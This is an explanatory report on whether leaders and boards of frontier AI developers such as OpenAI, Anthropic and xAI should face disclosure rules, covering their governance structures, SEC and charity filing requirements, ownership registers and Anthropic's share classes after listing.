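# Should the leaders and boards of frontier AI developers be subject to public disclosure rules?

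## Who runs the frontier AI developers, and who can remove them?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and few companies work at that scale. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Elon Musk's xAI is part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Google DeepMind is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models.

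The people who run frontier AI developers decide how to train the models, when to release them and which safeguards to put around them. A disclosure rule is a legal duty to report specified facts to the public or a regulator. Companies that sell shares to the public already have to follow many such rules. People disagree about whether the leaders of AI developers should face more of them, even at private companies, and whether the rules should cover their finances, their past conduct, who appointed them or who can remove them.

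### Boards, executives and what they owe

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, sets the top salaries and approves the largest decisions. It can also dismiss the chief executive if it loses confidence in them. Executive officers are the full-time senior managers who run the company, or a main part of it, from day to day. Most directors have another job and meet a few times a year, so they depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

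An executive can also be a director of the same company. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is its president and chairs the board. Sam Altman at OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta also sit on the boards that supervise them. To offset this, boards recruit independent directors, who have no ties to the company or its managers that the applicable rules treat as compromising. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but exempt controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic and Meta count as controlled companies.

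The distinction between board and management matters for AI because the decision to release a model may never go to a board vote. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough. A committee of directors can halt the release, but it has to step in to do so. Anthropic's procedure is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. A disclosure rule that covered only directors would therefore miss some of the people who make the initial, and often final, decision about a release.

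Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, and under Delaware law directors and officers owe two main duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest before their own. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision, even a disastrous one, if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake. If a director is on both sides of a deal, a court may ask for proof that the deal was fair.

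Directors owe neither duty to the public. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic have both partly changed that by becoming public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US companies make before they first sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as building and looking after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Anthropic has acknowledged that this legal form lets directors weigh, for example, the wider harm of deploying a system against the profit, but does not make them directly accountable to the people who would be harmed. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors strike the balance.

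OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is a charity with no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable mission. State attorneys general enforce those duties. Those of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring before it took effect in October 2025.

### The companies compared

The answers to the same five questions differ considerably across the industry. In the table, "private" means the public cannot buy the shares on a stock exchange.

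| Company | Legal form | Listed or private | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Number of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | Private | The Foundation | The Group's board, whose members the Foundation can replace | 9 at the Group, 11 at the Foundation |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Listed since 19 November 2026 | A trust elects four; shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote | The board; the trust only through the directors it elects | 7 seats, one of them vacant on 7 October 2026 |
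| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit corporation | SpaceX listed in June 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk | SpaceX's board, subject to Musk's own voting power | SpaceX names them in its filings |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a for-profit corporation | Alphabet is listed | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each | Alphabet's board for Alphabet; Alphabet's management for DeepMind | Alphabet names them in its filings |
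| Meta | For-profit corporation | Listed | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has most of the votes | The board, whose members Zuckerberg's votes elect | Meta names them in its filings |

Mistral, in France, and DeepSeek, in China, are private companies and do not make the filings about directors that US-listed companies must make. The rows for SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta describe only in general terms how each company is controlled, and their boards can change size at each annual election.

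The OpenAI Foundation had eight directors in June 2026, according to *Our structure*, OpenAI's public page on governance: the chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. In July the Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder and head of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the US bank BNY, would join its board and the Group's. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the choice of two bankers as preparation for a stock-market listing, which OpenAI was considering for 2027 at the earliest. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021. Christiano and Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the Group's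 as non-voting observers, while the other directors serve on both. If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors and the Group has nine.

The Foundation has broad power over the Group, but it may not be the only body that can remove a director. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that followed the restructuring closely, says the Foundation has an exclusive right to appoint the Group's directors but a non-exclusive right to fire them. The public page says only that the Foundation can replace directors at any time.

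NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct power over the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, the trustees would have to find directors willing to vote him out, or replace those who refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust.

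The trust's majority on Anthropic's board lapsed when a director left and was not replaced. Trust-appointed directors had become a majority when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined, as Anthropic announced at the time, but Jay Kreps gave up his trust seat in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that on 7 October, before the listing, the board had three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, with Kreps's seat still empty. The company's charter then let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably have been such a case, but a tied motion would have left him in office anyway.

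Meta's board can dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to remove the board. SpaceX appears to be closer to Meta than to Anthropic. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic plans to spread it among seven founders.

A board with the legal power to remove a leader may also be unable to make the removal last. OpenAI is the standard example. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, though neither group had a vote. Four days later, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns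 about AI safety, though people still dispute what happened. A disclosure rule could usefully show who may appoint and dismiss whom, but this information would not predict the outcome of a power struggle.

### Why a director's other interests matter

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence how a person carries out a duty to the company. A director can have a conflict without having done anything wrong, and companies often recruit people because they run something else. Taylor chairs both OpenAI boards and runs Sierra, an AI startup, according to Inside Philanthropy. Vélez and Vince each run a large bank. An AI startup may buy from OpenAI or compete with it, and a bank may be a customer or a lender. Shareholders and others with a stake in the outcome might want to ask about decisions that affect these other businesses, though the roles alone don't show that any of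 the three has put another company first.

Companies usually handle a director's conflict of interest internally. The director tells the rest of the board about the interest and takes no part in the decision, which lawyers call recusal. If the conflict is too serious for recusal, the director can resign. A related-party transaction is a deal between the company and one of its leaders, their relatives, its large owners or firms in which they have an interest. Delaware law protects such a deal more readily when directors without a stake knew the facts and approved it in good faith. Company law therefore already relies on disclosure, but to the board rather than the public.

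Christiano's appointment presents an unusually visible potential conflict of interest. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. In a note at the foot of its announcement, the Foundation stated that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Anyone can judge from this statement whether the recusal is enough. One could object that an adviser on AI standards who takes no part in evaluating models has given up much of the job. Checking whether he keeps to the recusal is harder, because that requires records of individual decisions.

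In a post, loops wrote that Kreps presumably left Anthropic's board because he had a conflict of interest, but gave no evidence for this. The presumption may be right, but outsiders who lack the facts tend to guess at a motive, which can be unfair to the director and unhelpful to the public.

Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker in a discussion of OpenAI that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires it to disclose so little. The more unusual a company's structure, the more it depends on the character of a few people, which strengthens the case for asking who they are. Frazier called the selection of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

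### Scrutiny, filing, publication and vetting

People who want AI leaders to be "more accountable" may be asking for any of four things, and they often treat an argument for one as support for another.

Scrutiny means questioning by reporters, legislators and opponents in court, and it needs no disclosure rule. It can go deep, because courts and legislative committees can compel testimony, but it reaches only people who have attracted attention or made enemies. Filing means that a regulator receives specified facts and keeps them confidential. Publication means that anyone can read them, including competitors and cranks. Vetting means that an authority judges the person and can bar them from the post. Financial regulators do this with a fit-and-proper test, which checks a person's honesty, competence and finances.

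Anthropic's route to the stock market shows the difference between filing with a regulator, press scrutiny, public disclosure and vetting. In June 2026 Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets. In September Reuters saw a copy and reported the founders' voting power. On 26 October the company filed the document publicly. Nobody vetted the founders at any stage. The front of the document carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the securities. The SEC checks what a company tells investors. It can ask a court to bar a person from company boards after a fraud, but it does not test beforehand whether someone is fit to run an AI developer.

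The case for publishing information about leaders differs from the case for vetting them or having them file it confidentially. Concern that no one has checked a chief executive's investments is a reason to require filing or vetting, and publication would help only if some reader did the checking. But publication is necessary if citizens should be able to judge for themselves who controls a powerful technology.

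The narrower questions about AI leaders can be sorted by whether they concern filing, publication or vetting. US securities law already requires filing and publication, and the listings of Anthropic and SpaceX show what publication reveals. Because OpenAI is private, the question of what stayed undisclosed there is largely about scrutiny. Whether the public has a claim of its own, apart from investors, is a question about publication. Which conduct is relevant to the job matters for both publication and vetting, but the answers may differ, since a regulator might properly weigh a fact that nobody should publish. Objections based on privacy and personal safety are strongest against publication and much weaker against filing. Banking and other regulated industries have experience with both vetting and public registers. US constitutional limits on compelled speech, meaning speech that the state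 forces on someone, mainly affect publication, though a compulsory filing can also raise constitutional problems. A legislature that wanted to cover leaders in its AI laws could choose filing, publication or vetting, which would burden the people concerned to very different degrees.

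## What must companies already disclose about their leaders?

In the US, what a company must disclose about its leaders depends mostly on its legal form. A private company reports very little. A charity reports what it pays its leaders, and a company with listed shares also reports their careers, their shareholdings and some of their conflicts of interest. Lawmakers wrote these rules for investors, donors, tax officials and the police rather than for citizens who want to know who controls a powerful technology, but those citizens can read whatever the rules make public.

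### Private companies

Every US company registers with a state. A Delaware corporation files an annual report with the names and addresses of its directors and one officer, and anyone can buy a copy. California requires companies that do business there to name their chief executive, secretary and chief financial officer in a filing that is free to read online. Since 2022, these companies have also had to declare whether any officer or director has an outstanding final judgment for breaking wage or labour law. This is unusual, because state filings rarely cover leaders' conduct. Neither state requires a company to report its leaders' pay, shareholdings, careers or outside interests.

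A private company that raises money from investors usually also files a Form D with the SEC, a short notice that it has sold shares without registering them for sale to the public. The form is due within 15 days of the first sale, and the SEC publishes it. In it, the company names its directors and executive officers and states how much it has raised and how much of that, if any, will go to them. Some companies never file a Form D because they rely on a different registration exemption that requires no notice.

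Most Form D filings rely on the Rule 506 exemption, which includes a crude fitness test. A company cannot use the exemption if a director, an executive officer or a holder of 20 percent of the votes has a disqualifying record, such as a conviction in the past ten years over a sale of securities, or certain court orders from the past five. The company checks for such records itself and normally does not publish the result.

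A company that never lists its shares may still have to begin full public reporting as it grows. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company must register with the SEC once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are, roughly, people and institutions wealthy enough to be legally presumed able to protect their own interests. The company has 120 days from the end of its financial year to register, and must then disclose most of what a listed company does.

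A large company can avoid this for a long time. The shareholder count leaves out employees who received their shares as pay, and an investment fund normally counts as one holder no matter how many people have invested in it. An AI developer with thousands of employee shareholders and a few dozen big investors may be far below the limit.

### Nonprofits

Larger US charities must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year and show it to anyone who asks. The form lists all the charity's directors and officers, paid or unpaid, and what each received from the charity and from related organisations, including any commercial subsidiary. It also names senior "key employees" who earn more than $150,000 and the five best-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000.

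Schedule L of the form covers deals with insiders. The charity reports business with a director, a director's relative or a company more than 35 percent controlled by insiders, generally once payments pass $100,000 in the year, though a single deal can count at a lower figure. It also reports outstanding loans of any size to insiders. The form does not cover a director's career, past court cases or personal investments.

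Disclosures on Form 990 also come late. With the usual extension, a charity whose year ends in December can file as late as mid-November of the following year, so a payment made in January may not be disclosed for almost two years. A charity's commercial subsidiary doesn't file a Form 990, so its deals with a director's other companies can go unreported, even though the charity's form does report the director's pay from the subsidiary.

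California is stricter with charities registered there. On the state's annual renewal form, a charity must declare any contract or other financial transaction with a director, or with an entity in which a director has a financial interest, however small. A charity that declares one must attach an explanation, and the state puts the forms online.

### Listed companies

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what public companies must disclose, and Items 401 to 407 cover their leaders. A company first makes these disclosures in the registration statement for its listing. It then makes them every year, mostly in the proxy statement that shareholders receive before they vote at the annual meeting.

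Item 401 requires a company to disclose each director's and executive officer's age, positions and business experience over the past five years, along with any family ties among them. For directors, the company must also list their other public-company boards and the experience or skills that led the board to choose them. It must also disclose any arrangement with another person under which someone became a director, which matters at a company where a trust or a founder fills certain seats.

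Under the same item, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.400*, a company must describe certain legal events from the past ten years if they are "material to an evaluation of the ability or integrity" of a director, a nominee or an executive officer. The list includes bankruptcies, criminal convictions, pending prosecutions, bans from the securities business and judgments for business fraud. It leaves out traffic offences and, for the fraud category, settlements between private parties. In answers collected in PwC's *Section 116. Item 401*, the SEC's staff said that bankruptcies in foreign courts count too. They also said that the duty does not extend to "significant employees", people who matter greatly to the business without being executive officers in name or in fact. A star researcher with no say over company policy could fall into that group.

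The SEC could have chosen a period other than ten years. Its *Disclosure Concerning Legal Proceedings Involving Management, Promoters, Control Persons and Others* (1994) proposed ten years and a longer list of proceedings. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) still set five years for small businesses, and the SEC did not adopt the longer period until December 2009.

Item 402 requires a company to explain how it sets pay and to publish pay tables for the chief executive, the chief financial officer and at least three other executive officers, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. Directors' fees go in a separate table. Newly listed companies can often disclose less, but not if their revenue exceeds $1.25 billion.

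Item 403 requires a company to disclose the shares owned by every holder of more than 5 percent of a voting class, each director, each executive in the pay tables, and all directors and executive officers as a group. Directors and officers must also report their own trades in the company's shares, normally within two business days. The Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act extended those reports to the leaders of foreign companies from 18 March 2026 (JD Supra, *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*). These rules cover only shares in the company itself, and no item in Regulation S-K requires directors to list what else they own.

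### Deals with insiders, and the ten percent exception

The public learns about a director's outside investments mainly through Item 404, the rule on related-party transactions. *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, the rule's text in the US government's online eCFR, requires a company to describe any transaction since the start of its last financial year that involves more than $120,000 and in which a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5 percent of the shares, and the close relatives and housemates of any of these. The company must name the person and give the approximate value of the transaction and of the person's interest in it. It must also describe its procedure for approving such transactions and identify any that bypassed that procedure.

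A company that is about to list must disclose its dealings with insiders for two further financial years. SEC staff have confirmed that this duty applies both to the registration statement for a first sale of shares and to the form a private company files when section 12(g) requires it to register. The public therefore learns nothing about these dealings while a developer remains private, then gets several years of them at once when it lists.

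The SEC has read parts of this rule broadly. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024) describes the SEC's case against the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft shareholder had sold shares to an investment vehicle affiliated with one of Lyft's directors. Lyft was not a party to the contract and had no material interest in it, but it had helped negotiate the terms and had obtained some provisions it wanted. The SEC decided that this made Lyft a participant and that it should therefore have disclosed the deal.

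The rule has a wide exception, however, for interests in other firms. Under Instruction 6, as published in the eCFR, a person has no indirect material interest in a deal if the interest arises only from being a director of the other firm, owning less than ten percent of its equity, or both. To apply the ten percent limit, the company adds up the stakes of all its directors, executive officers and large shareholders, and of their relatives. A similar exception covers limited partners, but none covers someone who helps to run the other firm as an executive.

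The exception exists because directors of large companies tend to own small stakes in many other companies, and if every stake counted, the serious conflicts would be buried in a long list of trivial ones. But the SEC defined "small" as a share of the other firm rather than as a sum of money. Nine percent of a supplier worth $20 billion is $1.8 billion, easily enough to influence a director's vote on a contract, yet it falls under the same exception as nine percent of a small shop. AI developers buy vast amounts of computing power from very large companies, so a director's stake in one of those suppliers may be well below ten percent and still be worth more than everything the developer pays the director.

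Item 407 partly fills the gap. A company must identify its independent directors. For each one, according to the eCFR text, it must also describe "by specific category or type" any ties that the board considered and that Item 404 did not require it to disclose. A category can be as vague as "ordinary-course purchases from a company in which the director holds a minority stake", so a reader may learn that a tie exists but not the supplier's name or the size of the stake.

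A small stake in a supplier does not prevent a director from counting as independent under the exchanges' specific tests. Nasdaq's test for payments between companies, for instance, applies to directors who are partners, controlling shareholders or executive officers of the other firm. The board must still decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment.

A listed company must report on Form 8-K within four business days that a director or top executive has left. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director sends about it. The company does not have to give a reason when a director resigns simply to "spend more time on other projects," or when an executive leaves.

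### The SEC's proposals of 2026

The SEC did not change any of these items on executives and directors in 2025, but it held a roundtable on pay disclosure that June and invited comments. Companies and their advisers complained of the burden, while investors were more supportive of the existing rules but found the filings repetitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and a senior colleague argued for what JD Supra calls "the minimum effective dose of regulation", and two proposals followed.

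The proposal of 19 May would reduce pay disclosure requirements for companies with less than $2 billion in public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold (Kesner and Weinstein, 2026, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*). Most US public companies are below that threshold, but no listed frontier developer would qualify for the reduced requirements on size alone.

The SEC's 13 November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would also affect the largest companies. It would focus pay disclosure on the chief executive and the chief financial officer, whereas companies now typically cover five people or more. The SEC (2026) reasons that investors generally care most about the pay of these two because they manage the company's most consequential matters. The threshold for reporting perks, such as private flights, would rise from $10,000 to $150,000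 a year, and companies would have more freedom to decide what counts as a perk. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026), a company might reasonably conclude that round-the-clock security for an executive is not a perk.

Other disclosure rules also use the list of executives in the pay tables, so shortening it would affect more than pay disclosure. The law firm Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) notes that the ownership table would no longer give individual figures for executive officers left off the list, unless they are also directors or hold more than 5 percent. Companies would no longer have to report an executive's departure just because that person was among the best paid, but they would still report departures from certain posts, including president and principal operating officer.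 Greenberg Traurig cites an SEC estimate that companies would file about 695 fewer Form 8-Ks a year.

The SEC's reasoning is plausible for most companies but fits an AI developer less well. If OpenAI listed its shares, the person its chief executive designates to approve releases might not be one of the two executives in the new tables. If that person were a head of research with a bonus tied to launch dates, investors would have reason to want to know about it. The current rules would require OpenAI to disclose that person's pay if it ranked among the top three after the chief executive's and chief financial officer's, but under the proposal disclosure would be voluntary. Morrison Foerster expects that investors may press companies to disclose more than the proposal requires, for example about a highly paid president or a likely successor.

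None of this is law yet. Comments on the November proposal are due by 19 January 2027. If the SEC adopts it during 2027, companies with a calendar financial year could use the new rules in their 2028 proxy statements and would have to use them in 2029. The proposal does not change the ten-year period for legal proceedings or the ten percent exception. According to Baker Botts, the SEC is preparing a further proposal on business, risk and governance disclosure, which could address both.

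### Registers of owners in the US and the UK

A beneficial owner is the person who actually owns or controls shares, even if someone else is named as the holder. Congress created a national register of beneficial owners in the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts. The register was meant to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. From January 2024, companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who exercised substantial control over them or held at least 25 percent.

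Courts suspended and revived the duty to report to the register several times around the filing deadline of 1 January 2025. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the US, and in August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information companies had already reported about US persons. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the US still have to file, and they report only owners who are not US persons. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*, FinCEN's reasons were privacy, the burden on business and the availability of the information elsewhere.

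On 27 October 2026 twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting duty and stop the data from being deleted. Oregon is leading the case, and its Department of Justice's announcement, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026), presents the register as a tool against money launderers and tax cheats. *BOI reporting*, published by Land Line for truck drivers who own small businesses, cites the lawsuit's figures that the original law covered more than 32 million companies and that fewer than 30,000 remain covered. FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. The law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it is unclear whether the deletion has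 started. US companies remain exempt while the case continues. New York has its own, narrower ownership filing.

The loss for anyone interested in AI leaders is smaller than these numbers suggest. The register was never public. Companies filed with a regulator, and the filings were open to law enforcement and, with the customer's consent, to banks. The register also exempted listed companies, charities and any company with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in US revenue and an American office, so the big AI developers would not have filed. It could have covered the small private companies through which a leader might hold a stake in a supplier or a start-up. Those filings would have been useful to an investigator looking for a hidden conflict of interest, but journalists could not have seen them.

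Britain publishes far more. Companies House, the UK's company registrar, runs a free online register with each director's name, nationality, occupation, month and year of birth and other UK directorships. It withholds the full date of birth and, normally, the home address. Since 2016 companies have also had to identify "people with significant control", including anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes and anyone with the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. If Anthropic were a British private company, the right to appoint a board majority would probably put the trustees of a body like its Long-Term Benefit Trust on the register. The EU's highest court has since limited public access to similar registers in member states.

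For years, the main complaint about Companies House was that it accepted any information people submitted, including joke entries and false names. It can now query filings, and new directors have had to verify their identity since November 2025, with existing directors required to do so over the following year. Large private companies in Britain also file full accounts, which show their directors' total pay and how much the highest-paid director received, but need not name that director. Their directors' outside investments stay private, much as in the US.

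### One director under three sets of rules

Suppose a fictional director, Ms Holt, sits on the board of an AI developer. She owns 4 percent of a $20 billion chip company, a stake worth $800 million, and that company sells the developer $3 billion worth of chips a year. Twelve years ago a court found in a civil case that she had defrauded a business partner. She later privately settled a former employee's workplace claim. She also gives $2 million a year to a federal political committee. The table shows where each fact would appear if the developer were a private company, a charity or a listed company.

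| Fact about Ms Holt | Private company | Nonprofit | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent of a chip supplier | No company filing | Not on Form 990; on California's renewal form, if the charity is registered there | Perhaps a general phrase in the passage on independence |
| Fraud judgment, twelve years old | Court records only | Court records only | Court records only, in most cases |
| Private settlement of a workplace claim | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |
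| Gifts to a political committee | Federal Election Commission | Federal Election Commission | Federal Election Commission |

The chip contract is 25,000 times Item 404's $120,000 threshold, but the listed company need not report the deal on Ms Holt's account because her stake is below ten percent. If the board considered the stake and still calls her independent, Item 407 requires the company to describe the type of tie. If the board decides she is not independent, that requirement no longer applies, so the public could learn less about her stake because the board took the conflict more seriously.

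The chip company probably won't disclose her stake either. If it is listed, it names only shareholders who hold more than 5 percent, and she holds 4 percent. In all three cases she should tell her fellow directors about the stake before they vote on the contract, but they have no general duty to disclose it.

The exception would no longer apply if her brother and another director of the AI developer owned a further 6 percent of the chip company between them, because the combined stake would reach 10 percent. It also wouldn't apply if the chip company paid her as a consultant, because her interest would no longer arise only from owning shares. In either case, the AI developer would have to decide whether her interest was material, and with $800 million at stake it would struggle to argue otherwise. It would then have to publish her name and the approximate value of her interest.

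If a leader of a listed company had a nine-year-old civil fraud judgment against her, the company would have to describe it if it were material to her ability or integrity. A twelve-year-old judgment would fall outside Item 401, and it would not count under the fitness test for private fundraising either. A listed company still may not omit a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading, so a proxy statement that praised her spotless business record would risk breaking that rule. A plain list of her jobs would probably be safe. Court files remain open to the public, but in practice only a reporter or an opponent with time to search will know where to look. A British court can disqualify someone from being a director for up to fifteen years, and the ban appears on a public register while it lasts, but a civil fraud judgment does not automatically lead to one.

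The company would not have to disclose the workplace settlement even if it were a week old, because neither Regulation S-K nor Form 990 covers such claims against a director. If the employee had sued first, the complaint would normally be in the court's public file, but it would contain an accusation rather than a finding.

Her political gifts are the easiest of the four facts to find. Federal political committees must report the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in a year, and the Federal Election Commission puts the reports online. This requirement applies whatever the developer's legal form. If she gave the $2 million to a nonprofit advocacy group instead, her name would usually stay out of the public record, even if the group spent part of the money on campaign advertising.

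## What did stock-market filings reveal about Anthropic and xAI?

Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both listed their shares in 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after test of disclosure law. While the two AI developers were private, outsiders relied on company announcements, state records and leaks for information. To list, Anthropic and SpaceX had to publish their leaders' career histories, shareholdings, pay and dealings with the company.

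### What outsiders knew about Anthropic

As a private company, Anthropic published more about its governance than the law required. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the trust wrote that it would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic also announced new trustees, such as the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and summarized their careers.

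Outsiders knew much less about how shareholders could undo this arrangement. Anthropic acknowledged that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the charter Anthropic had filed with Delaware, which contains the rules for the trust's special shares. It concluded that most of the shareholders' power over the trust probably came from a separate trust agreement, which the public could not see. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

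Outsiders could only guess how much of Anthropic its founders owned. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic describes five classes of common stock on the cover of its October filing. Two carry a share in the company's value, and the other three exist only to give certain people votes.

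| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
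| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust holds a single Class T share and generally has no vote on anything else that goes to shareholders.

Founder LLC's single Class F share decides most other matters, including who fills the remaining board seats. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, the share gains votes whenever Anthropic issues new Class A shares, so the founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote, enough to outvote all ordinary shareholders combined, however much stock the company sells.

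Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F vote, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of three other founders to control that vote. If no majority forms, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews. The other investors would then decide the outcome.

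The filing also showed who counts as a founder for this purpose. The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the company concedes that people often call him a co-founder.

Their control could last for decades. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment after a further 450 days. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the arrangement sooner. The trust would keep its own share. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, so shareholders could replace at most about a third of the directors they elect in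 a typical year.

### Could founders and employees overrule the trust?

Before the listing, a supermajority to overrule the trust would probably have needed votes from outside investors. The new share classes move some of that power to people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them.

The cover page is consistent with this reading, though it does not describe the procedure. Class E shares have no financial value and carry votes only on limited matters. The most likely reason to create such shares is to give employees a vote on changes to the governance structure. If changing the trust still takes a supermajority, the founders' 50.1 percent would not be enough, but employees could supply the remaining votes without any outside investor.

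How much this protects the trust depends on the voting rules. If employees vote as a separate class, they can veto a change the founders want. If the company counts their votes together with everyone else's, the founders need only enough employee votes to reach the threshold.

Many of Anthropic's employees may have joined because of its safety aims, and they could resist founders who wanted to abandon them. But employees also own shares or options that rise in value with the company's commercial success. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff sided with him. This suggests employees would be a weak check on founders who were united and popular, though they might be a stronger one if the founders were divided.

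### Committees, shareholdings and pay

Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect a majority of the board. It therefore doesn't need an independent nominating committee, the group of directors that normally proposes board candidates. According to KSL's report, Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. This means she helps choose people who will supervise her and her brother, although the trust can still elect whomever it wants to its own seats. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but its power exempted Anthropic from a rule that keeps managers out of choosing directors.

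At the time of the filing, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan knows an industry where regulators examine products before release, but neither man made his career in AI. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the trust, which he considers a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

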